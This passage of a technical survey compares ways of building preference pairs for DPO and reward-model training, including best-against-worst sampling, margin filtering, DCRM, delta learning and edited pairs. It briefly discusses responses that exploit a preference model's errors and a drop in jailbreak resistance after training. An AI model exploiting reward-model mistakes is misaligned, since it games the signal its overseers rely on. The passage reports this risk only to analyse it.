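Drawing more responses widens the gap without changing how the model writes. Take the Gaussian model with a spread of 1 for both quality and judging error, where the judge labels 75% of ordinary pairs correctly. Now let the judge score five responses, and pair the top one with the bottom one. Accuracy rises to about 92%. In this table, which follows from the model's assumptions, the true gap is the average amount by which the chosen response is better, counting wrong labels as negative:

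| Responses per prompt | Label accuracy | True gap | Gap in the judge's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 92% | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 64 | over 99% | 3.3 | 6.6 |

The judge's scores exaggerate the gap between the top and bottom responses because the judge has usually overrated the top one and underrated the bottom one. If the judge's error has the same spread as the responses' quality, half of the apparent gap is real. If the error has twice the spread, only a fifth is. Even when all five responses are equally good, the top and bottom scores differ by 2.3 on average, compared with 1.6 for an ordinary pair with real differences.

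Generating five responses also takes more compute than generating two. By the $(2a-1)^2$ rule, a label with 92% accuracy carries about 2.8 times as much signal as one with 75%, but needs 2.5 times as many responses, so the gain per response is small. A clearer benefit is that the chosen response is better, at 0.8 above the policy's average instead of 0.4.

Filtering by margin has much the same effect as best-against-worst selection. Keeping only the fraction $f$ of ordinary pairs with the widest apparent gaps gives an accuracy of $1 - f/4$ in this model. Keeping a third of the pairs also gives 92%, and requires six responses for each pair kept. Unlike best-against-worst selection, the filter tends to drop prompts that the policy always answers about equally well.

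All of this assumes that the judge's errors are random. Suppose the judge errs only because it prefers longer answers, and length is unrelated to quality. Accuracy with five responses is still 92%, but the chosen response is also the longer one in 92% of pairs, up from 75%. Its advantage in length has doubled along with its advantage in quality, so selection strengthens the training signal for length as much as the signal for quality.

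### Sixty-four samples for a reward model

In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) tested best-against-worst selection for training reward models. They first trained a preference model on half of a dataset of human comparisons. For each prompt in the other half, they sampled 64 responses from the policy at a temperature of 0.7 and used the preference model in a knockout tournament to find the best and the worst. They then trained the final reward model on equal numbers of human pairs and these best-and-worst pairs.

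To see what the selection contributed, they also tried adding other kinds of pairs. The table gives the results on summaries of Reddit posts. For the last column, each reward model ranked 64 summaries, and a separate model trained on held-out human labels compared the top-ranked one with a single summary from the policy.

| Pairs added to the human data | Agreement with held-out human labels | Win rate of the reward model's pick |
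|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Two random responses | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Best against a random response | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Best against worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Training on ordinary pairs labelled by the preference model made the reward model slightly worse. Pace and colleagues attribute this to label noise, since the preference model had to pick a winner in every pair, however close. They used GPT-4 to check the labels and found that accuracy rose with the number of samples, eventually exceeding that of the human-labelled pairs people had been most confident about. Keeping only the pairs the preference model was most certain about improved the reward model further.

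Pace and colleagues also compared West-of-N with ordinary RLAIF and with RLCD, adding each kind of data to the same human labels. West-of-N improved the reward model most, although RLAIF did well when GPT-4 was the evaluator. The comparison with RLCD does not isolate the effect of selection, because other models wrote RLCD's responses, while the policy wrote West-of-N's. When Pace and colleagues started from RLAIF labels instead of human ones, best-against-worst pairs still helped, and the result was similar to starting from human labels.

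The selection depends heavily on the preference model, and gains were smaller where the model was less accurate, as on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Pace and colleagues prove that if the model's probabilities are never off by more than $\epsilon$, a best-against-worst pair has the right label with probability at least $1 - 2\epsilon$ as the number of samples grows without limit. The proof assumes that every prompt has some pair of responses with a certain winner. The guarantee is weak for a biased model, because an error of 20 percentage points on some kinds of response lowers it to 60%. Pace and colleagues worried that drawing many samples would turn up responses that exploit the preference model's mistakes, but they saw no sign of this with up to 64 samples.

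### The lowest score makes a poor rejected response

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, did see a decline when they trained policies directly with DPO. They sampled responses at a temperature of 0.8, scored them with a public reward model called ArmoRM, and paired the highest with the lowest. They measured the result on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of a GPT-4 model. The win rates here include a correction for length:

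| Policy | Before DPO | Best and worst of 2 | Best and worst of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, lightly fine-tuned | 7.5% | 10.7% | 16.6% |
| Mistral 7B, lightly fine-tuned | 6.9% | 15.1% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 23.8% | 31.9% | 45.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6% | 22.0% | 31.0% |

Choosing the best and worst of five responses, instead of sampling only two, more than doubled the improvement for three of the four models. More samples eventually stopped helping. For Llama 3 Instruct, the win rate was 46.9% with 20 samples, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

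Since a larger sample changes both responses, Xiao and colleagues varied them separately. They computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards for each prompt, then built pairs from the responses closest to fixed points on that scale. The table shows Llama 3 Instruct with 400 samples per prompt:

| Rejected response | Win rate, highest-scoring response chosen | Win rate, response at $\mu + 2\sigma$ chosen |
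|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| $\mu - \sigma$ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| $\mu$ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| $\mu + \sigma$ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 28.4% | not applicable |

The chosen response is the same within each column, so these runs are good evidence that the gap in quality itself matters. DPO added less than 5 points to the untrained model's 23.8% when the rejected response was nearly as good as the chosen one, and more than 24 points when it was average. Using a worse-than-average rejected response added little more, and using the lowest-scoring one lowered the result by about 7 points or more.

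The flat middle of the table fits the earlier finding that DPO depends mainly on the quality of the chosen response. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* also proves that a training step leaves the probability of a high-reward response unchanged if that response isn't in the data. The result is idealized, because a real network generalizes between similar responses, but it supports the paper's advice to select for good responses as well as clear preferences.

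Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop in performance when the lowest-scoring response is used to overfitting, because pairing it with the highest-scoring response gave the lowest training loss but not the best policy. They also argue that the reward gap grows with the number of samples until the loss saturates. That argument is less convincing, since the DPO loss uses only which response won, not the reward model's scores. A simpler possibility is that the worst of 400 responses is often abnormal, such as garbled or off-topic text, and a policy can learn to avoid such responses without learning much about good answers.

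The drop is unlikely to be due to chance. In runs with 200 samples, choosing the lowest-scoring response gave 43.1%, choosing the one nearest $\mu - 4\sigma$ gave 43.6%, the one nearest $\mu - 3\sigma$ gave 44.1%, and the one nearest $\mu - 2\sigma$ gave 48.1%. If rewards are roughly normal, the lowest of 200 lies about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, so the first three runs mostly used the same responses. That makes them rough repeats of one another, and their results differ by only one percentage point.

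For practical use, Xiao and colleagues suggest rejecting the worst of five random samples and choosing the best of as many as the compute budget allows. The worst of five averages about $\mu - 1.2\sigma$, not the $\mu - 2\sigma$ they want it to approximate, but according to their own table this hardly matters. With this rule, three models kept improving up to 200 samples, and the fourth got slightly worse after 100. The gains are modest for the amount of extra sampling. Llama 3 Instruct reached 49.1% when the best-scoring response of 400 was paired with one at $\mu - 2\sigma$, compared with 45.2% in their own five-sample run and 48.2% in the five-sample run that Meng and colleagues published in 2024.

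It is not obvious why 64 samples helped Pace's reward models while 60 hurt this policy. A reward model learns something correct when it learns to score rare, bad responses low, whereas DPO uses its updates to make those responses even less probable. Also, half of Pace's training pairs were human comparisons, which kept ordinary pairs in the data. Both groups kept the temperature fixed, so their results don't show whether a higher temperature could replace some of the extra samples.

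### Moderate margins in a pool of many models

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, found that wide margins can do more harm than narrow ones. For each prompt they collected four responses from the policy, an 8-billion-parameter model called Tulu 3, at a high temperature, and four from a pool of other open models. Llama 3.1 70B scored each response from 0 to 9 without seeing the others. They then ran DPO on sets of pairs that differed in score by 1 point, by 2 or 3 points, or by 4 or more. The table shows the advantage of the middle group, in points:

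| Benchmark | Over a margin of 1 | Over a margin of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all benchmarks | 1.29 | 5.42 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 3.35 | 7.42 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user prompts) | 0.2 | 11.8 |

He et al. explain that response pairs with narrow score margins are noisy, while those with wide margins make the task too easy, so the policy overfits. Moderate margins also worked best when Qwen2.5 72B scored the responses.

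A margin of 1 is the smallest difference possible on this scale, and none of the three groups included pairs with equal scores, which are about as common as pairs one point apart. The good result for a margin of 1 therefore doesn't mean that near-ties are harmless.

The poor result for wide margins may have as much to do with where the responses came from as with the size of the margin. The models in the pool differ greatly in quality, with Phi-3-mini averaging 3.6 points and most of the others between 6 and 7. When the margin is 4 or more, the rejected response will therefore often come from a weak model, and the policy can learn to avoid that model's style instead of its mistakes. In Xiao's experiments, where both responses came from the policy itself, a gap of four standard deviations worked very well.

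Other choices mattered more than the margin. With the margins matched, pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or 9 outperformed those whose chosen response scored 6 or less by 9.35 points. When He and colleagues added their recommendations one at a time to a set of 14,000 pairs, the average score rose by 5.3 points. Moderate margins contributed 0.45 points of that gain, and high scores contributed 1.36.

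The judge's scoring method also mattered. Scoring each response separately to build pairs produced a policy about 2 points better than comparing responses side by side. Averaging five scores sampled with randomness, which should reduce noise, lowered the result by 1.9 points. He and colleagues attribute this drop to losing the consistency of a single score generated without randomness. Averaging may also have let in more close pairs, because two responses that tie at 7 on a single score can't form a pair unless averaging separates them, for example into 7.2 and 7.0.

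### Dividing the margin by the distance

A score margin doesn't show how much else differs between two responses. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a measure that does, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the difference between the two responses' reward model scores, again from ArmoRM. The edit distance $e_\Delta$ is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the untrained policy. The measure is therefore high when the quality gap is large and the surface distance is small, as with "Mixing them is safe" and "Mixing them is unsafe".

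Typical margins in their data are a few hundredths, so the numerator is close to $r_\Delta/4$. A pair with a margin of 0.03 and a total distance of 300 scores about 25% higher than one with a margin of 0.04 and a distance of 500. One weakness is that two near-duplicates with a distance of 5 and a margin of 0.001 would outscore both pairs, even if that margin is pure noise. The formula also favours short responses, which have fewer tokens to change.

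Huang and Goyal used the measure to compare three ways of building a dataset from 60,000 prompts. In the first, both responses come from one model and the reward model picks the winner. In the second, they come from two models and the reward model again picks the winner. The third uses the same mixed pairs but always prefers the stronger model's response. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o-mini as judge:

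| Training pairs | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| Both from the policy | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Both from Gemma 2 9B | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Both from Mistral 7B | 15.5% | 19.4% |
| One from Gemma and one from Mistral | 14.1% | 20.0% |
| The same, Gemma's always chosen | 13.3% | 10.3% or 17.8% (the paper gives both) |

Pairs from a single model had the highest DCRM and generally gave the best results. The setup in the last row did poorly because the policy learned the stronger model's style.

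For each single-model pair, Huang and Goyal sampled five responses and took the two with the widest margin, but for each mixed pair they sampled one response from each model, without selecting among candidates. Part of the apparent effect of the source therefore comes from pairing the best response with the worst in the single-model pairs.

A fairer version of the experiment used the mixed pair with the widest margin, chosen from five responses per model. This raised the result for mixed pairs to 16.2% for Llama 2, higher than with Gemma or Mistral alone, and to 21.7% for Llama 3.2, between the results for those two. Only the policy's own responses still did better than mixed pairs for both Llama models, by about 6 points for Llama 2 and 1 point for Llama 3.2.

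He et al. had earlier reported that, with margins matched, pairs of one response from the policy and one from another model beat pairs from the policy alone by 2.56 points. This result and Huang and Goyal's seem opposed but are compatible, because Huang and Goyal's mixed pairs contained no responses from the policy.

Across 13 ways of building the dataset, DCRM correlated at 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward margin alone. DCRM's correlation was 0.49 on Arena-Hard and only 0.20 on MT-Bench, a test of conversations with several turns. On AlpacaEval, edit distance and the difference in log-probability each correlated almost as strongly as the combined measure, at −0.51 and −0.55. With so few datasets, these differences mean little.

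A better test is to select pairs by DCRM and train on them. Huang and Goyal call this best-of-$N^2$ pairing, because it searches all the pairs that $N$ responses can form. In each cell below, the first win rate is for the pair with the widest margin and the second for the pair with the highest DCRM, from the same pool of responses:

| Source of the responses | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2B |
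|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | 22.4% → 22.4% | 22.8% → 24.8% | 27.0% → 28.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.5% → 17.4% | 19.4% → 21.7% | 23.0% → 26.7% |
| One response from each of two models | 16.2% → 16.8% | 21.7% → 24.5% | 24.4% → 26.1% |

A win rate near 20% on 805 questions has a sampling error of about 1.4 points, so most of these gains are unconvincing on their own. But none of the nine is negative, and they average 1.8 points, so accounting for surface distance seems to work slightly better than selecting by margin alone. It also adds almost no computation, since most of that goes to sampling and scoring the responses. Huang and Goyal suspect that Llama 2's own responses left no room for improvement because they were already so alike.

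To see what the margin contributes, they removed it from the formula and picked the two most similar of Llama 2's five responses. This comes close to measuring directly how much near-duplicate wording reduces the benefit of training. The win rate was 14.8%, so training on the most similar pairs kept less than a quarter of the improvement. Removing the edit distance instead gave 24.0%, slightly better than the full formula, which doesn't show that both distances are necessary.

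Even well-chosen pairs differ in many irrelevant ways. Huang and Goyal had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between the responses in each of 200 pairs per dataset. When Llama 2 wrote both responses, only 42% of those differences were relevant, such as differences in correctness, and also favoured the chosen response. Selecting pairs by DCRM changed this share by −0.3 to 2.8 points across six datasets, which may be noise.

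### Easy pairs and hard pairs

These experiments mostly favour pairs with a clear gap, but one result from He and colleagues seems to favour close pairs. They sorted prompts by how much the scores of five models' responses varied. They found that training on prompts with a variance of at most 1.5 produced better policies than training on prompts with a higher variance, by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard. They conclude that models learn more from fine distinctions than from obvious errors.

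However, five scores that meet the cutoff, a variance of 1.5 or less, can still include two that are 2 or 3 points apart, but not two that are 4 apart. If the training pairs came from those scores, the filter mainly removed pairs with the wide margins that had already done badly, and still allowed pairs with the moderate margins that had done best.

Much of the disagreement about easy and hard pairs comes from measuring the gap between responses on different scales. For a prompt in He's middle range of variance, one standard deviation is between 1.2 and 1.7 points, so a margin of 1 is about 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations and a margin of 4 is about 2.3 to 3.3. Xiao and colleagues got poor results at a gap of one standard deviation and excellent results at four. On this rough conversion, training on very narrow gaps was less effective than training on wider ones in both studies, but the studies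 differ on how large a gap can be before it is too wide. The mixed pool of models is a plausible reason for He's lower limit.

A theorem in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) also supports using easy pairs, in which the better response has both a much higher reward and a much higher probability under the policy. DCRM, by contrast, penalizes a large difference in probability. But the theorem is about how quickly DPO's gradient shrinks. When the policy already ranks a pair correctly, the gradient may shrink quickly because there is little left to learn.

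Whether discarding uncertain pairs helps also depends on who labels them. Pace and colleagues found that it helped with model-labeled pairs, while Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020 that it hurt with human labels on the same kind of summaries. Pace and colleagues offer two explanations. Human-labeled pairs are expensive to replace, whereas a model can always generate more. Human labels on close pairs may also still be informative, because people's choices are a better guide to the true preference than a model's predictions of those choices.

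## Experiments that label pairs by how they were made

RLCD chooses the preferred response based on the prompt that produced it. Other methods always prefer the stronger model's response, or edit a response to make it better or worse and prefer the version meant to be better. These labels avoid a judge's position and length biases. They also can't be ties, so every pair enters the training data with a winner, even when the two responses are equally good.

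### A weak model over a weaker one

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given answers, and it usually helps only if those answers are better than the model's own. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that preference training can improve a model even when both responses in a pair are worse than its own, as long as one is better than the other. They call this quality gap the "delta".

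Their clearest demonstration replaces quality with something easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model, writes an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Geng and colleagues trained it on responses with fixed numbers of headings:

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
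| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings in both responses | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning moved the model towards writing three headings. DPO pushed it in the direction from the rejected response to the chosen one, far past anything in the data, until nearly every word was a heading. Training on pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed the count. The jump to 81 headings also shows a risk of DPO, which can amplify any consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses, including one that nobody wants.

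To test the idea on general quality, Geng and colleagues used model size as the label. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the 3B version answered the same 50,000 prompts, and DPO trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels instead lowered the average to 63.2, and fine-tuning the model on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. The 0.4-point gain is small, but it came from chosen answers that the model could already write.

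The main experiment simplified Tülu 3, an open recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant. The original recipe collects responses to 271,000 prompts, many of them from strong models, and has GPT-4o score them. It then pairs the highest-scoring response with a lower-scoring one. The scoring alone costs about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting policy, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which has had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They replaced the rest with two small models, one to write every chosen response and a smaller one to write every rejected response. The table gives averages over eleven benchmarks:

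| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Policy's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several models | 63.0 |

The best of the low-compute datasets matched the original one with about 6% of the computation for generating responses. The same Qwen pairing also raised the score of another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0, while that model's own preference data raised it to 54.8.

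Qwen 2.5 3B is about as good as the policy on average, but it is much better at competition maths, scoring 63.1% on a set of problems where the policy scores 31.2%. The policy's rise to 42.6% on those problems could therefore be ordinary learning from a stronger model. That explanation is less plausible for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Llama 3.2 3B scores 75.7% on it and the policy started at 76.0%, but training on the Llama pairs raised the policy to 81.5%. Training with chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which scores only 66.2%, raised it to 79.8%.

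To check the labels, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the best dataset. Its labels matched the size labels on 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from size labels, so changing about a fifth of the labels made little difference. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels also produced answers about 200 characters longer and did worse on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length. Geng and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's preference for long responses. In their size-labelled data, chosen responses are slightly shorter than rejected ones (709 tokens against 777). They suspect that the smaller models sometimes repeat themselves until they hit the length limit. If so, part of what the policy learns may be to avoid such repetition.

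Model size is a bad preference label for any quality that gets worse as models grow. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak (to trick into answering harmful requests) than the 1.5B model, with average resistance of 57.6% against 71.1% on three tests. Training on this pairing lowered the policy's resistance from 90.1% to 74.7%, which Geng and colleagues attribute to the larger model being the less resistant one. That can explain only part of the drop, because the original Tülu 3 data also lowered resistance, to 79.1%, and the Llama pairs lowered it to 82.0% even though the larger Llama is the more resistant of the two. They suspect that the shared prompts cause the general decline.

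### How wide the gap has to be

Qwen 2.5 comes in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, so there are 21 ways to pair a larger model with a smaller one. Geng and colleagues built a dataset from each pairing and trained the same policy on it. They measured the quality gap by having GPT-4o score 10,000 responses from each model on a scale of 1 to 5.

The policy's performance rose with the average gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fits the same curve. Its chosen responses are better than those from Qwen 2.5 3B (4.44 points against 3.98), but both datasets have gaps past the point where the curve flattens. Similarly, Xiao and colleagues found that among samples from a single policy, an average response was nearly as useful a rejected example as a much worse one.

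Three of the 21 datasets gave worse results than their gaps would predict. Preferring the 1.5B model to the 0.5B model helped less than expected, probably because the 1.5B model is so much weaker than the policy. Preferring the 72B model to the 32B or the 14B model left the policy worse than it started. Geng and colleagues found that DPO made both the chosen and the rejected responses less probable in those two runs. They suggest that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the policy's own, because training then discourages good behaviour. But something else must matter too, because pairs of 32B and 14B responses also came from models much stronger than the policy and did not leave it worse than it started.

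The quality of the chosen responses had a limited effect on DPO. Geng and colleagues compared the best dataset for each model that wrote chosen responses, and found that performance improved little once that model was about as good as the policy. Fine-tuning on the same responses helped only when they came from a model stronger than the policy, and the gains grew as that model got stronger. Even so, DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model beat fine-tuning on responses from the 72B model.

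They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. A student and two teachers each sort points into two classes, using a vector of weights. The correct weights are $\theta^*$, and a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and $\theta^*$. Training makes the stronger teacher's answer more probable and the weaker teacher's less probable. When the teachers agree, the two effects cancel and the pair does nothing. Averaged over all points, each step moves the student in the direction

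$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

where $\theta_c$ belongs to the stronger teacher and $\theta_r$ to the weaker one. The stronger teacher is better aligned with $\theta^*$, so the difference points partly towards $\theta^*$ even if both teachers are worse than the student. It also contains the teachers' errors. In a space with many dimensions, random errors are nearly at right angles to the student's own, so at first they do little harm. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs improve the student if there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

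The improvement in this example is tiny. For typical teachers, the label is right on about 61% of the points where they disagree. Stopping training at the best moment raises the student's accuracy from 80% to about 80.2%, while training for much longer eventually lowers it to about 57%, below both teachers. These figures follow from the geometry of the model and are not in the paper. The theorem shows that weak pairs can help, but it doesn't explain a gain of six points. It also treats the teachers' errors as random. If the stronger teacher always uses more bold text, training also pushes the student toward bold text, and more pairs from the same teachers won't average this out.

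Two open models released in 2025, SmolLM3 from Hugging Face and Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, reportedly also used preference pairs with one response from a large model and one from a small model. Their success is weak evidence that these pairs helped, because other stages of training also shaped the final models.

### Source labels that favour style

Huang and Goyal got much worse results from the same kind of label. Always preferring Gemma 2 9B's response to Mistral 7B's was the worst overall of their three ways of building a dataset, and they conclude that it left the policies worse than before training. Their full results are more mixed. Each cell gives the score before and after training:

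| Policy and preferred source | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Gemma over Mistral | 12.6 → 13.3 | 10.4 → 9.0 | 5.41 → 5.24 | 8.9 → 6.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, Gemma over Llama 3 8B | 12.6 → 14.0 | 10.4 → 9.5 | 5.41 → 5.63 | 8.9 → 10.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma over Mistral | 14.2 → 17.8 | 15.3 → 13.8 | 4.66 → 4.54 | 10.9 → 14.9 |
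| Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma over Llama 3 8B | 14.2 → 10.3 | 15.3 → 8.2 | 4.66 → 4.84 | 10.9 → 13.2 |
| Gemma 2B, Llama 3 8B over Mistral | 16.1 → 16.8 | 10.3 → 16.2 | 4.80 → 4.53 | 5.4 → 6.2 |

Where the paper gives conflicting scores for Llama 3.2, the table follows its appendix. By those figures, 11 of the 20 scores rose.

The harm to Llama 2 is clearer on two other tests. When Gemma's responses were always preferred to Mistral's, Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 23.3% to 18.6%, and its score on MixEval-Hard, a mixture of difficult questions from existing benchmarks, fell from 24.6 to 20.6. When a reward model instead chose between the two models' responses to the same prompts, the scores were 22.2% and 25.7. Both runs used responses from the same two models, so the drops came mainly from the labels.

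Many of those labels were probably wrong, because a model that is better on average can still give the worse answer to a particular prompt. The reward model scored Gemma's response higher in only about 70% of pairs, and always choosing Gemma's response halved the average reward margin, from about 0.020 to 0.010.

Differences in style between Gemma's and Mistral's responses made the problem worse. Emoji and formatting markers were much more common in Gemma's. Huang and Goyal counted which tokens became more common in Llama 2's answers after training on these pairs. Of the ten with the largest increases, five were emoji, and most of the others were markers for bold text and bullet points. Llama 2's answers also became about 22% shorter, which may be why its AlpacaEval score fell without the correction for length and rose with it.

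Wrong labels and style differences reinforce each other. Suppose Gemma's responses are better 70% of the time but recognizably Gemma's nearly all of the time. If the label always favours Gemma, style predicts the label almost perfectly and quality predicts it only 70% of the time. If a reward model assigns the labels, quality predicts the label almost perfectly and style predicts it only 70% of the time. DPO trains the policy to tell chosen responses from rejected ones, so learning the style reduces the loss more when the labels are based on source.

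Stylistic differences between responses can make training harmful even when most labels are right. In a separate experiment, Huang and Goyal trained Llama 2 to prefer human-written solutions to its own on 6,725 GSM8K problems. The policy initially solved only 23.9% of the test problems, so the human solutions were presumably better in most pairs, but after training it solved 18.2%. It began to write repetitive text full of meaningless calculations and used more digits, which were also more common in the human solutions. Training ran for five passes over the data, which may have been long enough for the policy to overshoot, as it did with the headings.

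### What could reconcile the two findings

A difference in label accuracy explains some of the conflict. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels in the Qwen data, while Huang and Goyal's reward model agreed with about 70% of the labels in their data. If agreement equaled accuracy, the $(2a-1)^2$ rule would give each Qwen label about 2.3 times as much signal as each of theirs. The comparison is rough because the graders differ.

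But a wider gap doesn't reliably fix the problem. Huang and Goyal paired responses from Gemma and Llama 3 8B and always labelled Gemma's as preferred. The average reward margin in this dataset was 0.022, slightly wider than in the dataset of Gemma and Mistral pairs that the reward model labelled. For Llama 2, the two datasets gave similar results on everything except uncorrected AlpacaEval. For Llama 3.2, the corrected AlpacaEval score was 10.3% with the source labels and 20.0% with the reward model's labels.

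The choice of models is a more convincing explanation. Geng and colleagues paired models from one family, which probably had similar training and so share many formatting habits, whereas Gemma, Mistral and Llama come from different companies. The Qwen responses often differed a lot on the surface, but when Geng and colleagues read through pairs, they found no single difference common to all of them. In some pairs, only the larger model was correct. In others, it gave more detail, or showed its reasoning where the smaller model gave only an answer. Differences that vary from pair to pair partly cancel out, while a habit like using emoji separates the two models in the same way every time. How consistently the styles differ may therefore matter more than how much the responses differ on the surface, though neither group measured consistency in a way that allows a direct comparison.

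The two studies also started from models at different stages of training. The gains of two to six points were for Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had never had preference training, whereas Huang and Goyal trained finished chat models. When Geng and colleagues used size labels on a finished chat model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, its AlpacaEval 2 score rose by only 0.8 points, from 24.9% to 25.7%, which is close to the 0.7 points that Llama 2 gained from Gemma over Mistral. So on similar policies, the two studies agree more closely than their headline results suggest. Llama 2 could still have improved much more, since selected pairs of its own responses had raised the same score by almost 10 points.

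These explanations predict different results. Training the same Tülu model on pairs from two model families, with the same quality gap as the Qwen pairs, would show how much of the harm comes from style.

### Why not imitate the stronger model?

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) argues that when a stronger model is available, fine-tuning on its answers is often just as good as using preference pairs. It notes that popular RLAIF pipelines first fine-tune on answers from a weaker model, GPT-3.5, and then use a stronger one, GPT-4, as the judge. The gain credited to AI feedback might therefore come from using a better model.

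They tested this on several pretrained models with one fixed set of prompts. For RLAIF, they fine-tuned each model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then ran DPO on the other 90% with GPT-4 or Claude as judge. Each pair contained one teacher response and one policy response, because this worked better than two policy responses. RLAIF usually raised the win rate on AlpacaEval by more than 10 points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers. But fine-tuning on the judge's own answers to all the prompts matched or beat RLAIF for every model. When the first stage of RLAIF also used the judge's answers, the preference stage added little or nothing. The same model served as judge in training and in testing, which should have favoured RLAIF.

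Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a toy problem in which a policy chooses among 100 actions. The teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile of reward, and the student's on the 40th. Imitating the teacher brings the student close to the teacher's level. RLAIF instead compares pairs of the student's own choices. Because few of those have high reward, the student improves but stays well below the teacher, even when the labels are based on the true reward.

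Delta learning doesn't need a better teacher, which matters because the strongest models may not have one and imitating a weaker model does harm. Geng and colleagues showed this by taking a public preference dataset and removing every response written by a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the remaining chosen responses lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it slightly, from 63.9 to 64.5. The experiment with headings also shows that a language model can go far beyond the best response in its data, unlike the student in the toy problem.

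This reply doesn't refute the objection where a strong teacher exists. Geng and colleagues found that DPO on weak pairs beat fine-tuning on Qwen 2.5 72B's answers, but their policy, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, had already been fine-tuned on even stronger answers, written by people or GPT-4o. They acknowledge that this may have left less to gain from more fine-tuning. Still, both the weak pairs and the original Tülu 3 data added about six points to that model, which is evidence against any general claim that preference training adds little after fine-tuning on strong answers. Sharma and colleagues worked with earlier models and one benchmark, and they expect RLAIF to do better when the pairs include good enough responses and the labels are accurate.

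Their experiments also varied which model wrote the responses in the pairs. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% when trained on pairs built with its own responses and 68.5% with pairs built from Llama 7B's. Llama 7B reached 45.0% with its own and 47.6% with Mistral's. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the source of the responses made no clear difference. The choice of model to train changed the win rate by more than 20 points.

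### Editing one response into the other

Editing limits differences in style more directly, because most of the text can stay the same. An early example is CLAIR, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed in 2024. As Huang and Goyal describe this approach, a stronger model revises the rejected response, and the revision becomes the chosen one. If the reviser changes only what is wrong, the two responses differ in quality but little in wording, like "Mixing them is safe" and "Mixing them is unsafe". Huang and Goyal object that this requires a stronger model, which brings back the question of whether to imitate that model instead.

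In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) edit responses to create differences between them for a medical question-answering system from Alibaba. They have a strong reason to do this, because medical experts found no significant difference in correctness in up to half of the response pairs they compared. Users can mark an answer with a thumbs up or down, but they seldom rate several answers to the same question.

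The system turns a single rated answer into a pair. A model first analyzes the answer's strengths and weaknesses on points such as correctness, completeness and relevance, and uses this analysis to check whether the user's rating is reasonable. This filter matters because Xu and colleagues judged 96% of likes in a sample to be reasonable, but only 76% of dislikes. Another model then rewrites the answer to either spoil a strength or fix a weakness. The system also makes pairs by sampling new answers at different temperatures. Finally, an AI judge checks every pair.

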